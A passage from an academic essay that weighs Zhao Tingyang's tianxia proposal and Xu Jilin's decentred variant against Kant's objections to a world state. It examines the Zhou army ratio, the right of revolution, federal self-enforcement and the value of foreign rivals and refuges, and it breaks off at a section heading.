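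Zhao's view of consent makes this more worrying. He told Müller that a constitution should be a contract between the government and everyone, and among all the people themselves. He said that no existing constitution has had everyone's agreement, and that since complete agreement is almost impossible, the system that reason would choose comes closest to it. Kant used a similar test for laws within a state, asking whether a whole people could agree to them, but on Kleingeld's reading he did not accept it as a justification for forcing states into a union. If a system's reasonableness can substitute for actual acceptance, the founders of tianxia could overrule a country's refusal as irrational.

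Yang's second argument is about what happens to those who resist. Schmitt thought wars fought for universal peace are crueller than wars between rival states. Rival states can treat each other as equals with opposing interests, and stop once the enemy has withdrawn behind its own border. A power that fights for universal peace sees its opponent as a criminal against humanity, recognizes no limit on the means it may use, and calls the war a sanction or a police action.

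Zhao conceded in the 2005 book that tianxia would still contain friends and enemies. He expected it to dissolve cultural conflicts, which he considered the deepest, and hoped that negotiation would settle political and economic ones. Yang answers that people resort to war when negotiation has failed.

Schmitt exaggerates if he means this as a general law. Police in well-governed countries use limited force against people whom nearly everyone regards as criminals, and officers who exceed the limits can be taken to court. The restraint comes from laws and judges that the police do not control. Zhao's 2009 account includes no comparable restraint on a punitive expedition. It limits the size of the centre's army and allows revolution against a centre that betrays justice, but it gives an accused sub-state no independent court in which to dispute the charge before the troops arrive.

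### Xu Jilin's tianxia without a centre

Xu avoids most of these difficulties by removing the centre. He describes the old order as three concentric circles. The emperor ruled the innermost circle directly and the border regions indirectly, and countries in the outermost circle paid tribute. Xu writes that this order's expansion brought religion and civilization to the surrounding peoples, along with violence, subjugation and enslavement. He considers any plan to restore it reactionary and unrealistic.

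Xu's "tianxia 2.0" adds the equality of sovereign states to the old ideal of values that hold for everyone. In it, no state or people is at the centre or ranks above another. But Xu wants what he calls universal civilization to limit sovereignty. He means values that many civilizations have come to share, and he does not want one people to export them to the rest.

Xu expects these shared values to be few. He borrows Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, an agreement that people with different religions and philosophies can each accept for their own reasons, but he thinks Rawls applied it at the wrong level. In his view, a single country needs substantial common values, while international society can support only a "thin minimalist ethics". He thinks Western human rights standards are already too substantial for that.

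Xu's design answers Kant better than the other one does. It has no ruler who could become a despot, does not merge states, and would still work if a country kept to itself. Xu shares Kant's dislike of merging states, and calls a single homogeneous state covering the world "always terrifying".

The principles by which Xu limits sovereignty would be difficult to enforce. Criticism from other countries could give them some force, and Xu himself wants China to stop answering critics by saying that a matter concerns its sovereignty and is nobody else's business. Criticism might restrain a government that cares about its reputation, but a government ready to invade its neighbour has usually decided to bear the criticism. Other states could then impose sanctions together, but the strongest of them would decide who had broken the rules, as Schmitt complained of the League of Nations. A common court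 with the power to enforce its rulings would be fairer, but it would bring back the centre that Xu has removed.

Without such a court, Xu's order is roughly Kant's league with a shared minimal ethic. That may be the most that states would accept, and it is much less dangerous than a world government. But one of Zhao's two reasons for reviving tianxia is that international politics has never resolved a deep conflict. Xu's design still relies on international politics, so Zhao would have to give up that reason to adopt it.

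## Does the layered order keep the centre in check?

Xu avoids the danger of a despotic centre by doing without one. Zhao keeps a centre, so he needs something to restrain it. His oldest safeguard comes from the Zhou system, in which the units below the king had their own land, customs and soldiers, and enough of them acting together could overthrow him. Such an arrangement might answer two of Kant's objections. Local governments would apply local rules, so the centre's laws would not have to reach every village. And a ruler without foreign rivals would still need the goodwill of armed neighbours inside the order.

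### The Zhou institutions

In Zhao's 2009 account, the Zhou system is a monarchy with some aristocratic elements. The king directly rules only the royal domain, or "King-land", which is about twice the size of a large sub-state and four times the size of a medium-sized one. An open network of sub-states surrounds it, and their number depends on the terrain and on how many peoples and cultures there are. The sub-states run their own affairs, but they need the centre's recognition and owe it contributions.

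The armies are in fixed proportion, with six divisions for the centre, three for a large sub-state, two for a medium-sized one and one for a small one. Zhao takes these figures from the *Institutions of Zhou* and the *Commentary of Zuo*, two ancient classics, and from a twelfth-century writer on military systems. A medium-sized sub-state has a third of the king's army but only a quarter of his land. Zhao concludes that a dominating superpower is nearly impossible in such an order, and that the threat of revolution keeps the centre from becoming oppressive.

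People may also move to any state and work there. This puts some pressure on rulers, because a bad one loses farmers, taxpayers and soldiers. But most of the pressure falls on the sub-states, because a family can escape a sub-state's ruler by leaving but remains under the centre's laws wherever it settles.

Finally, a centre that betrays justice or abuses its responsibilities loses its legitimacy, and its subjects may overthrow it. Zhao (2006), in *Rethinking Empire from a Chinese Concept 'All-under-Heaven'*, traces this right to the mandate of heaven, the old Chinese doctrine that heaven entrusts rule to whoever deserves it and can take it away. A new ruler is legitimate if he rescues people from a terrible situation and most of them welcome him, and he remains so if he maintains the order that most people want. Zhao cites Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, who treated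 the people's support as proof of a ruler's claim to power.

The Zhou needed such a doctrine because they had overthrown the Shang. According to Zarrow's summary of Zhao's book, the Shang had claimed that heavenly power belonged to their clan, and the Zhou replaced that claim with a mandate that depended on moral conduct.

Zhao's two articles differ on how much authority the centre has over the sub-states. In 2006 he wrote that it never interfered unless one sub-state declared war on another, and he described the sub-states as independent in military power, economy and culture. The powers he listed in 2009 are much broader. The army ratio matters much more on the later account, because the centre has many more opportunities to abuse its position.

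### Six against three, two and one

If all divisions are equally good and the larger army wins, two large sub-states can match the centre, as can three medium-sized ones or six small ones. One more small sub-state would give the rebels the advantage. But if one large sub-state sides with the centre, their combined army has nine divisions, and the rebels need three large sub-states just to match it.

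| Situation | Rebel divisions | Divisions on the centre's side |
|---|---|---|
| Two large sub-states rebel | 6 | 6 |
| Three medium-sized sub-states rebel | 6 | 6 |
| Six small sub-states rebel | 6 | 6 |
| Two large sub-states rebel and a third joins the centre | 6 | 9 |
| Three large sub-states rebel | 9 | 6 |

The last two rows differ only in what the third large sub-state does. If it sides with the centre instead of the rebels, the rebels go from three divisions ahead to three behind, because they lose its divisions and the centre gains them. The centre can therefore defend itself most easily by striking a bargain with one of its potential enemies.

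Zhao does not say how many sub-states there would be. If there were four large, six medium-sized and twelve small ones, they would together have 36 divisions to the centre's six. The centre could not survive a general revolt, but the sub-states would have to agree to mount one. Rebelling first would be dangerous, because a large sub-state acting alone would face an army twice the size of its own, and the centre could declare it an outlaw and call on the others to help punish it.

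A game in de Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, a draft paper on how federations survive, makes the problem more precise. Each of *n* players can pay a cost of 1 toward a shared good. Each contribution produces a total benefit of *b*, which all the players divide equally, whether they paid or not. Since *b* is greater than 1 but smaller than *n*, the group gains from every contribution while the contributor loses by it. The game repeats without end, and if anyone fails to pay, the rest stop paying for good. Cooperation can then last only if every player gives the next round a weight, relative to the present one, of at least

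(*n* − *b*) / (*b*(*n* − 1)).

De Figueiredo and Weingast use the game to explain why states need a central government, but it also applies to resisting one, since every sub-state gains when another restrains an unjust centre. When *b* is 1.5, two large sub-states can keep cooperating if each values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. Three medium-sized sub-states must value it at least half as much, and six small ones at least 0.6 times as much. So although all three coalitions equal the centre on paper, the one made up of the weakest sub-states is the hardest to hold together. Cooperation is harder in a real revolt than in the game, because the rebels may not get a second round.

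James Madison (1788), in *Federalist* No. 46, did a similar calculation to reassure Americans who feared the proposed federal government. He reckoned that the country could support a standing army of 25,000 or 30,000 men at most, and that the states could oppose it with a militia of nearly half a million, outnumbering it by more than sixteen to one. Zhao's centre is much better placed against any single opponent, since even a large sub-state has an army only half the size of the centre's.

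Madison's numbers are long out of date, since no state governor today commands forces that could stop the US army. The states still have their own legislatures, courts and taxes, so something other than the military balance must be protecting them.

### A right of revolution without a judge

Suppose two large sub-states march on the royal domain, either because the centre has become a tyranny or because they want its land. Together they have six divisions in both cases, so nobody can tell from the ratio of forces whether the revolt is just.

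Under the mandate of heaven, the people's support is supposed to settle this. Zhao would measure that support by observing social trends and whom people freely choose to follow, rather than by elections, which he thinks money and the media distort. But during a revolt, both sides will say that the people are following them. It may become clear which side is right only after one has won, when it is dangerous to have followed the other.

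The American Civil War shows the danger of relying on armed sub-states. In 1861 eleven states, seeking mainly to preserve slavery, claimed a right to leave the Union, raised armies and fought the federal government for four years. If the states had still had the military advantage Madison described, they might have succeeded. When members can easily defeat the centre, they are safer from oppression by it, but it is less able to stop them from oppressing the people they rule.

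In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:319), Kant denies that a constitution can give anyone such a right to resist the supreme power, even when that power breaks the constitution. He argues that anyone meant to restrain the supreme power would need at least as much power himself, to protect the people he called on to resist. He would also have to give a binding judgement on who was in the right. But someone who could do both would be the real supreme power, so the constitution would contradict itself by giving that title to somebody else.

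The Zhou design meets Kant's condition about power, because two large sub-states together have exactly as much as the centre, but it doesn't settle whose judgement is binding in a dispute. If the coalition's verdict binds the king, the coalition is the real ruler. If nobody's verdict is binding, the dispute goes to war, which Kant thought could never show who was right. Kant held that people must obey a new government after a successful revolution, but he denied that success made the revolution lawful. The mandate of heaven is less strict, since a victorious rebel can usually point to his supporters as evidence that heaven had chosen him.

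Kant's argument is strong against a right of armed revolt, but his premise about power is too sweeping. Courts regularly restrain governments without commanding any soldiers. Kant himself allowed a parliament to refuse a government's demands, which he called negative resistance and distinguished from taking up arms.

Federal constitutions extend this idea by entrenching their members' powers, so the centre cannot remove them on its own. An amendment to the Swiss constitution needs a majority of both the voters and the cantons. The German constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish the country's division into states. No American state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. In the Berlin discussion that Zhao and colleagues published, Celikates said that defenders of global democracy usually favour a federal system with dispersed power because they hope to avoid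 the despotism Kant feared.

The Zhou sub-states had armies but no guaranteed legal status. On Zhao's account, a sub-state is legitimate only when the centre recognizes it, so the centre could withdraw recognition from any sub-state that was organizing against it. That sub-state would then have to fight to keep its status, whereas a Swiss canton can defend its status in a vote.

### Order copied downward, ethics carried upward

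Zhao also connects the layers through what he calls transposition, in which political order moves downward from the world to the state and then to the family. He draws on Mozi, a philosopher of the fifth century BC, who blamed disorder on conflicting interests and opinions and believed that only leadership could end it. Mozi thought the world too big for the highest government to manage alone, so he divided it into sub-states and smaller units, each of which would take its institutions from the level above.

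In Zhao's account, ethics moves upward from the family, which he regards as the natural home of love, mutual concern and obligation, and he wants states and finally the world to follow its example. In the 2009 article he holds that a political system is valid if and only if it is also a suitable ethical system. According to Zarrow, Zhao thinks the tension between the upward and downward movements allowed the Zhou order to correct itself.

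Families exist before any government appoints them, so they could provide a standard that rulers did not write, but a family cannot enforce that standard against a king. The sub-state has the means to do so, but it takes its form from the centre. In 2006 Zhao wanted all levels to be "essentially homogenous" and compared this uniformity to that of nature. If every level copies the same pattern, a mistake in the pattern appears everywhere, and nobody can point to a neighbour who does things differently and better. Federations get much of their value from such differences, because one member can try a policy while the others watch.

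Lower levels that copy the top need not obey it, however. The regional states of the Zhou were small replicas of the royal state, with their own armies, officials and policies, which is one reason they could manage without the king. They resisted him effectively but did not use their strength to build a monarchy with better limits. Zhao told the Berlin meeting that the powerful states of the later Zhou never thought of founding a new system and only tried to become the new masters of tianxia. Units modelled on the top seem more likely to compete for the top position than to limit it.

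Zhao has since weakened the upward movement. In Berlin he agreed with Celikates that political legitimacy cannot be derived from ethics, and he described political rationality as the main feature of tianxia and ethical value as a by-product. Zarrow finds it unclear whether Zhao wants to restore the circle between family and world in a future order. If only the downward movement remains, the lower levels would receive their institutions from the centre and have no independent standard for judging it.

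### What happened to the Zhou

Bronze inscriptions and archaeological finds suggest that the Zhou order began more coercively than Zhao describes. After defeating the Shang, the Zhou kings installed relatives and allies as rulers of conquered regions and tied other leading families to the royal house by marriage. They therefore interfered more in local government than the Shang, who had mostly left local groups to govern themselves.

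Good evidence supports the division between a royal domain and regional states. Lei reports that the court directly governed the valley of the Wei River and the plains around Luoyi, near modern Luoyang, while regional states controlled the Fen River valley, the North China Plain and the lands to the south.

The evidence for the army ratio is weaker. Most scholars think the *Institutions of Zhou* was written centuries after the founding and describes an ideal government. Inscriptions from the period mention Six Armies in the royal domain and Eight Armies in the east. Nobody knows how large these units were or whether they kept the same strength. But if each was comparable to one of Zhao's divisions, the king had fourteen, and matching him would have taken five large sub-states instead of two. The king also appointed the commander of a force in what is now northern Shandong, far east of his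 capital. This force was possibly a royal garrison close to a regional state. The early kings may therefore have kept order because they were much stronger than Zhao's design allows.

Their strength did not last. Around 957 BC, nearly half of the royal armies perished on a southern campaign. Recovery was difficult because sending troops from the Wei valley to the eastern plain may have taken up to two months. In the ninth century BC, one king attacked the regional state of Qi, and the ruler of E, another regional state, led a rebellion that almost brought down the dynasty.

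In 842 BC an uprising drove King Li into permanent exile. This is the best Zhou example of a check on a bad ruler, because the dynasty survived and a new king later took the throne. But in Chinese tradition the rebels were the people of the capital, who were close enough to the king to know what he was doing and to reach his palace. They did not need a coalition of sub-states with six divisions.

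In 771 BC invaders from the west killed King You, and the court moved east. The royal house never recovered its political and military dominance. Sun's 275 years end here. Zhao counts 800 years, but by Zarrow's account, Zhao's own book describes the system as declining for the last 500. That leaves roughly 300 years in which it could have worked as Zhao describes, which is close to Sun's figure.

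The later centuries were violent. Victoria Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, counts 256 wars involving great powers between 656 and 221 BC. Her comparison of ancient China with early modern Europe shows both how coalitions can restrain a strong state and how they fail. For more than three centuries, each state that tried to dominate the others eventually fell back. For example, an alliance led by Qi checked the southern state of Chu in 656 BC, and the state of Jin checked it again in 632 BC.

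Qin broke the pattern with reforms that began in 356 BC. Its rulers replaced nobles with appointed officials, extended their administration down to individual households, introduced universal conscription, gave land to the registered male population and taxed nearly everything above subsistence. These reforms show a weakness in any fixed ratio of armies. A sub-state that controls its own economy and administration can build a larger army than the ratio allows unless somebody notices and stops it in time.

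The other states mostly failed to unite against Qin. Qin started 51 wars involving the great powers after 356 BC and won 47 of them, and Hui finds that these wars drew only eight allied responses. Meanwhile, Qin's six main rivals were attacking one another. When several powers did combine in 284 BC, they crushed Qi, which Qin had helped to make their target.

Qin was also good at breaking up alliances. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) if he would abandon his alliance with Qi. After he did so, Qin gave him only six *li*. In 247 BC an allied army under a general from Wei defeated Qin, which then bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. His king dismissed him, the alliance dissolved, and no effective one followed. By 221 BC Qin had annexed all its rivals.

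In Hui's cases, states resisted a rising equal after the royal centre had lost its power, so they do not directly test whether sub-states can restrain a centre. But sub-states facing an unjust king would have the same trouble agreeing on who the enemy was, and the king could offer the same bribes.

### Can Zhao set the history aside?

In Berlin, Ralph Weber of the University of Basel objected that Zhao supports his historical claims almost entirely with Chinese scholarship and ignores a large body of European and American research. Weber added that some specialists believe recently excavated texts require a complete rewriting of early Chinese history. Where ancient thinkers disagree, Zhao tends to treat one as filling a gap left by another, so that they all support one unified picture.

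Zhao answered that the excavated texts are valuable but did not shape China, because people had forgotten them for two thousand years. He argued that the texts that stayed in circulation formed Chinese political thought, and he sees no evidence that they are less authentic. This is a reasonable defence of a history of ideas, but it does not help him show that the army ratio ever restrained a king, since an idealized account of government can influence readers even if it was never true.

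Zhao's broader answer to Sun, that the theory does not rest on Zhou history, protects the concept of a world with no outsiders but not the army ratio, which is a claim about how rulers and their rivals behave and needs some evidence. Weber observed that tianxia hovers between what once existed and what ought to exist, which gives Zhao room both to attack and to retreat, but he can't do both on the army ratio.

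### Too weak or too strong

Zhao's own explanation of the Zhou system's fall weakens his case more than his critics' objections do. In 2009 he wrote that the system declined because it was "too good to exist". Its designers had limited the centre's power for the benefit of the sub-states, and the centre could not cope with the ambitions of the strongest ones. The limits that were supposed to make the centre safe therefore also left it unable to keep order.

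Zhao credits this argument to Li Si, the chief minister of Qin. Zhao told the Berlin meeting that the First Emperor originally wanted to rebuild the tianxia system, but Li Si talked him out of it by pointing to the weakness of the layered order. Li Si argued that a centralized state might be smaller than tianxia, but its ruler would have more actual power and would not have to watch his vassals go to war again.

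In his later book, as Zarrow summarizes it, Zhao gives other causes. The kings gave their vassals more than they received and eventually ran out of land to distribute, while the vassals enriched themselves. Zhao concludes that the ancient economy could not support the institutions, which leaves open the possibility that a richer world could. But the book also describes the sub-states as so numerous, and therefore so small, that they could not threaten the king. If so, their armies could hardly have restrained him unless they combined. Zhao wants the sub-states to be too weak to break the order and strong enough to punish the centre, and he does not explain how they could be both.

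Federations in general face this problem. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* (de Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast, 2007) describes how a centre that is too strong dominates its members, but if it is too weak, the members stop contributing and the system falls apart. Reducing either danger makes the other worse.

Kant expected a world state to become despotic first and then decay into anarchy. Under the Zhou, royal authority decayed first, a long period of wars followed, and centralized rule came last. The layers gave some protection against the collapse Kant described, because the regional states could go on governing when the king no longer could. But Zhao's safeguard relies on those states to check the centre, and it gave no protection against a despot who rose from among them. The ruler who ended the system came from one of these states,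 and his empire broke up within about fifteen years, much as Kant would have predicted.

A defender of Zhao can reasonably reply that a centre can be strong enough to defeat any one sub-state but too weak to defeat most of them together. The six-to-three ratio seems designed to achieve this. But an ambitious coalition can be as large as a just one, so no ratio can let the centre defeat the first and still lose to the second. The defender therefore has to add some way for the sub-states to judge when to act together against the centre and when to support it.

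In de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, a constitution helps states settle on the same response to a centre that takes too much. If the constitution forbids the centre to dismiss a sub-state's government and the centre does so anyway, every sub-state can see that the centre has broken the rule, and each knows that the others can see it too. The first to object is then less likely to stand alone. In the version of the paper published in 2005, de Figueiredo argues that a federal structure survives only if the centre and the states both have incentives to meet their obligations. A clear public rule gives them such an incentive, because whoever breaks it can expect a united response.

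This also offers a way around Kant's contradiction. A court could judge whether the centre had broken the constitution, and the sub-states could refuse money or troops until it complied. Neither would become a new supreme power, because the court would have no army and the sub-states would have no right to judge their own case. The sub-states might still fail to act, or act without waiting for the court, but they would no longer have to guess whether an army's cause was just from its size.

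Zhao could adopt such a design, since he wants a world constitution, but he would have to give up parts of the Zhou model. In that model the centre decides which sub-states are legitimate, so it could disqualify any that took it to court. It also has its own large domain and the biggest army, so it would suffer less when sub-states withheld their contributions. Zhao would also have to say whether sub-states may leave, because in de Figueiredo and Weingast's model a centre can take more from its members the more they would lose by leaving.

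The army ratio would not work in the modern world. A small state with nuclear weapons can deter a much larger one, so six divisions against three would matter little if the sub-states kept such weapons. If the sub-states gave all their nuclear weapons to the centre, no coalition of them could safely rebel. Zhao lists nuclear weapons among the problems that the upper layer should handle, but he does not say who would hold them.

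## Does having no outside remove a danger or a safeguard?

If the centre held all the nuclear weapons, its subjects could not hope to overthrow it by force. Rulers in Kant's Europe also faced pressure from abroad. A king who ruined his country could lose a war to his neighbour, and his ablest subjects could move there. Kant thought foreign rivals protected what little freedom most people had. Zhao wants an order with no outside, because he thinks lasting peace is impossible while anyone remains an outsider.

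### Zhao's argument

Zhao defends the principle of no outside in his 2009 article. His argument has four steps:

1. A state cannot keep order at home while the world around it is in disorder.
2. As long as anything remains external to a political system, disorder can come from there, so only a system with nothing external to it can claim perpetual peace.
3. A political order should therefore extend as far as possible, and in the end take in all peoples and all lands.
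4. Nobody is essentially incompatible with anybody else, so such an order has no grounds for treating any group as foreign or pagan.

Zhao supports the first step with a saying of Lü Buwei, a chief minister of Qin who died in 235 BC. Lü said that no state is safe in a disordered world and that no family survives when its state is in turmoil. Zhao supports the last step with an old argument that heaven is impartial, so everything under it belongs to everyone. He thinks this may explain why the Chinese rejected the idea of a chosen people and the dominance of any one religion.

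He also retells a story about a man from the state of Jing who lost his bow and did not mind, because another man of Jing would find it. Confucius said it would be better to leave out Jing and say only that one man lost a bow and another found it. The philosopher Laozi preferred to leave out the word "man" too. Zhao wants people to think of the whole world as a family home in this way.

In his lectures on ethics, which Fang quotes, Kant conceded that a friend to all humanity spreads his goodwill so widely that he loses his attachment to individual people. Kant still valued the love of humanity, but he feared that demanding it in the abstract would produce indifference. So even if the law treated no one as a foreigner, most people could still care little about what the world government did to strangers on another continent.

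The first step is too strong as Zhao states it. Sweden and Switzerland kept order at home through both world wars, although they had to arm themselves and ration food. The weaker claim that disorder abroad makes order at home less secure is hard to deny, because weapons and epidemics cross borders.

But even the weaker claim does not lead to a universal order, because a neighbour can be foreign without being hostile or chaotic. Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905, and the two countries have not fought since. Zhao has good reason to say that a lasting peace leaves nobody as an enemy, but he needs a further reason to say that it rules out independent neighbours.

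Including everyone in tianxia would not end mass violence. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864 took place inside the Qing empire and killed some 20 million people, more than most wars between states. In a world with no outside, such a war would count as a civil war, but it would kill just as many people.

Zhao has a better argument about harm that countries can shift onto others. A country that burns coal gets all the electricity and suffers only part of the damage to the climate. A single authority responsible for everyone would have no outsiders to bear the rest. This is a good reason for common rules on problems that cross borders, but such rules do not always require a world government. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that had not joined. Every member of the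 United Nations eventually joined. Zhao's case is stronger for climate change, which is harder to solve this way because fossil fuels matter far more to every economy than those chemicals did.

### Kant's case for rivals

In *Conjectural Beginning of Human History* (1786), Kant calls the danger of war "the sole thing that moderates despotism" (8:120). A ruler who fears his neighbours needs his subjects' wealth, so he leaves them a freedom he would otherwise take away.

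Kant had made a similar argument two years earlier, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View*. He wrote that no state could neglect its internal culture without losing influence over the others (8:27–28). A state that restricted civil freedom would soon harm its trade, and then its strength abroad.

In the 1786 essay (8:121), Kant uses China to illustrate what happens to a state without rivals. He writes that because of its location, China may have to fear an occasional unexpected raid but no powerful enemy, and that every trace of freedom there has therefore disappeared. Zhao takes his model from the same country, though from the Zhou dynasty rather than the empire of Kant's day.

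The example is weaker than Kant supposed. The Mongols completed their conquest of China in 1279, and the Manchus, who took Beijing in 1644, still ruled China as the Qing dynasty in 1786. Chinese families also bought and sold land, traded over long distances and moved to new provinces, so Kant exaggerated when he wrote that no trace of freedom was left.

Kant was closer to the truth about his own time. In the 1750s the Qing destroyed the Zunghars, their last serious rival on the steppe, and in the 1770s and 1780s the Qianlong emperor's officials hunted down and destroyed more than 2,000 written works. That sequence fits Kant's theory, but earlier Qing emperors had also punished writers harshly when the Zunghars were still a threat.

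Kant also did not think that all contact with foreigners was good for freedom. He valued commerce because it promoted stability at home and peace abroad, but he also praised China and Japan for restricting it, as Ypi notes in *Commerce and Colonialism in Kant's Philosophy of History*. His argument about despotism depends on a ruler having to match rivals, and a few foreign merchants in a port would not create the same pressure.

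Zhao cites Mencius in support of the mandate of heaven, but on foreign threats Mencius is closer to Kant. Hui's *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese State-making* begins with Mencius's saying that people "survive in adversity and perish in ease and comfort". In the same passage, Mencius warns that a state will perish without orderly families and trustworthy gentlemen, and without the threat of foreign invasion. Because he mentions good people at home alongside enemies abroad, the passage leaves open whether a ruler with honest advisers could do without the enemies.

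On the same page as his remark about China, Kant calls war an indispensable means of advancing culture at humanity's present stage. He thought lasting peace would do people good only once their culture was complete, and "God knows when" that would be. But by 1795 he considered peace an immediate duty. The two positions are compatible if states can put pressure on one another without fighting, which Kant's league was meant to make possible. Its members would stop going to war but remain separate, so they could still compete in trade and learning.

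### Rival, refuge and comparison

Kant's argument covers only one benefit of having an outside, which is that rivals can take advantage of a ruler who governs badly. A foreign country can also be a refuge for people who need to escape their government. People who stay can compare it with their own country and see that things could be different.

Free movement between Zhao's sub-states could provide some of this, though mostly against a bad sub-state.

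| What an outside provides | Against a bad sub-state | Against a bad centre |
|---|---|---|
| A rival | Other sub-states attract its workers and taxpayers | Nothing short of a revolt |
| A refuge | Any other sub-state | Nowhere, if the centre's law applies everywhere |
| A comparison | The policies of other sub-states | The past, and whatever people can imagine |

The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that households choose among local governments much as shoppers choose among goods, and that their choices show governments what people want. The centre of Zhao's order would learn nothing and lose nothing when a family moved between sub-states, because the new sub-state would owe contributions on what the family produced there.

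The centre might still prefer a rich population to a poor one. But Kant's ruler has to keep up with his neighbours, and a ruler without neighbours can let people become poorer if that makes them more obedient.

Migration between sub-states is also a poor substitute for a foreign refuge. Before the Civil War, people who escaped from American slavery could reach free states inside the same union, but the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials there to help send them back. The Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to block the law, but the US Supreme Court overruled that court in 1859. Thousands went on to Canada, where American law did not apply.

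Kang Youwei, the reformer who imagined a united world without nations, survived because he could flee abroad. In 1898 the Empress Dowager Cixi crushed the reforms he had promoted and had six of the reformers executed, including his younger brother. British officials helped Kang escape to Hong Kong, and he went on to Japan. He wrote much of his book about the united world while in exile in India, but in that world he would have had no foreign country to flee to.

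A world constitution could reduce this problem by allowing sub-states to refuse to hand over people the centre wanted for political offences. This rule would protect people, but only as long as the centre obeyed it, whereas Japan did not need the Chinese government's permission to shelter Kang.

Sub-states provide better comparisons, to the extent that they can differ despite Zhao's preference for a single pattern. But people could not compare the centre's laws with any others, because those laws would apply everywhere.

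People could still compare the centre with earlier governments. Confucian scholars did this for centuries, praising the early Zhou to criticize their own rulers. Li Si, the Qin minister who opposed the layered order, saw that such comparisons threatened the government. In 213 BC, eight years after Qin annexed its last rival, he proposed burning most privately held books and executing anyone who used the past to criticize the present.

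### What rivalry did in China and Europe

China and Europe both went through centuries of competition between states, but only China's ended in a lasting empire. Hui (2005) finds that China between 656 and 221 BC resembled early modern Europe in its alliances, growing trade and centralized bureaucracies, and that citizenship rights emerged in both. She therefore rejects the idea that Europe was bound to have checks and balances and China a coercive empire.

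This part of her work supports Kant. A ruler who needed peasants to fight and farm had good reason to offer them something in return. Scholars also benefited from having more than one court to choose from, until 221 BC, after which there was only one. Confucius and Mencius had travelled from state to state looking for a ruler who would listen, and could leave when one did not.

But Qin, the state that controlled its population most thoroughly, won the same competition. Kant assumed that a ruler could become strong only by leaving people free to become rich. Qin gave people a reason to work by granting them land, but it became strong without allowing free discussion or free movement.

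Broadstreet's *Why War Didn't Make the Chinese State* raises a related difficulty for the theory that war builds states. It accepts that frequent wars helped create Qin's bureaucracy, and calls Qin the world's pioneer in state administration. Anyone comparing the two ends of Eurasia at the time would have expected the modern state to arise in the east. The political scientist David Stasavage calls China's course the bureaucratic path. He argues that rulers with capable officials need assemblies less, because they can collect taxes without consent. A foreign threat can therefore lead a ruler either to bargain with his subjects or to build a stronger bureaucracy to control them, and Kant considered only the first response.

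In *The China Order* (2017), the political scientist Fei-Ling Wang argues that the imperial order that Qin and Han created was despotic and stagnant, and that China did better when it had to deal with other states as equals. His main example is the Song dynasty (960–1279). In 1005 the Song made peace with the Liao, their northern neighbour, and promised it 200,000 bolts of silk and 100,000 ounces of silver a year. The two emperors recognized each other, and the peace lasted more than a century.

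Wang's book uses one model to explain a great deal of history. Under the unified Qing, China's population roughly doubled during the eighteenth century, which is hard to reconcile with simple stagnation. The Song economy also benefited from printing and faster-ripening rice, and the Song state was a large empire that governed most Chinese people. So the Song dynasty's success does not show that rivalry caused it.

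The treaty with the Liao is better evidence against Zhao than the prosperity is. Two dynasties whose rulers each claimed the mandate of heaven were at peace for more than a hundred years, each with a powerful state outside its borders. The peace was not perpetual, since it ended when the Song joined a new power, the Jin, in attacking the Liao. But it lasted about a third as long as effective Zhou rule did, on the most favourable plausible estimate, and neither side had to absorb the other.

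In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the Stanford historian Walter Scheidel uses European history to make the case for political division. He argues that Europe became rich because nobody managed to rebuild the Roman Empire. Rome at its height ruled about four-fifths of Europe's people, and no later state came close. Someone with an unwelcome idea could therefore try another ruler. Columbus failed to win over the king of Portugal before he found support in Spain. When the Ming court ended its ocean voyages in the 1430s, there was no second Chinese court to take them up.

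Other historians put less weight on political division. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as the richest parts of Europe until the late eighteenth century, and that Europe then pulled ahead because it had conveniently located coal and the resources of the Americas. If he is right, unity did less economic damage to China than Scheidel believes. Eighteenth-century India, like Europe, was divided among competing states, but it did not industrialize.

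Besides, Scheidel is mainly explaining growth, not freedom. A divided Europe contained the Dutch Republic, but also serfdom in Russia and the absolute monarchy of Louis XIV. Division did reliably give Europeans somewhere else to go. When Louis withdrew toleration from French Protestants in 1685, some 200,000 left despite his ban on leaving, and many settled in the Netherlands, England and Prussia.

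Some defenders of tianxia admit that its record is poor. SOAS China Institute's *Rethinking Tianxia and Global Governance in 2025* (2025) says that a ruler could lose the mandate of heaven and that neighbouring states paid tribute partly out of respect for the centre's moral authority, but also that "in practice power often eclipsed virtue". Sun Xiangchen told the Berlin meeting that tianxia had been more despotic in practice than its ideal.

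Zhao can answer that imperial China does not count against him, because he thinks the first emperor distorted tianxia. Still, later emperors claimed to rule all under heaven, and the claim did not make them govern better. The idea of an order without outsiders does not seem to restrain the person at its centre, so institutions have to.

### What rivals cost

The evidence so far gives Kant qualified support, but his safeguard, the danger of war, is a terrible one. The Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) killed perhaps a fifth of the population of the German lands. For that danger to moderate rulers, wars must sometimes happen, and nuclear weapons have made the worst possible war far more destructive than any war Kant knew.

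The danger of war can also make governments more despotic. In 1918 an American court sentenced the socialist politician Eugene Debs to ten years in prison for a speech against the war. From 1942 the US government held about 120,000 people of Japanese descent in camps, most of them American citizens. Stalin justified his purges as a defence against foreign agents. Each of these governments could point to an outside enemy. A government with no outside would lose that excuse, although it could still accuse people of rebellion.

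North Korea is especially hard for Kant's argument to explain. It has lived under the threat of war since 1950, next to a much richer rival whose people speak the same language. According to Kant's argument, this threat should have forced its rulers to allow their people enough freedom to produce wealth. Instead, they built nuclear weapons, which protected them without making the country rich. Kant's mechanism depends on armies that only a productive population can pay for, so it weakens when a poor state can deter a strong one.

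Zhao is therefore right that rivalry is dangerous, and Kant is wrong if he thinks it reliably produces freedom. But most of the danger comes from armed rivals. People can find refuge in a peaceful foreign country and compare its government with their own, and neither benefit requires war. Zhao gives up both benefits when he abolishes the outside to end war.

### A despotism without neighbours

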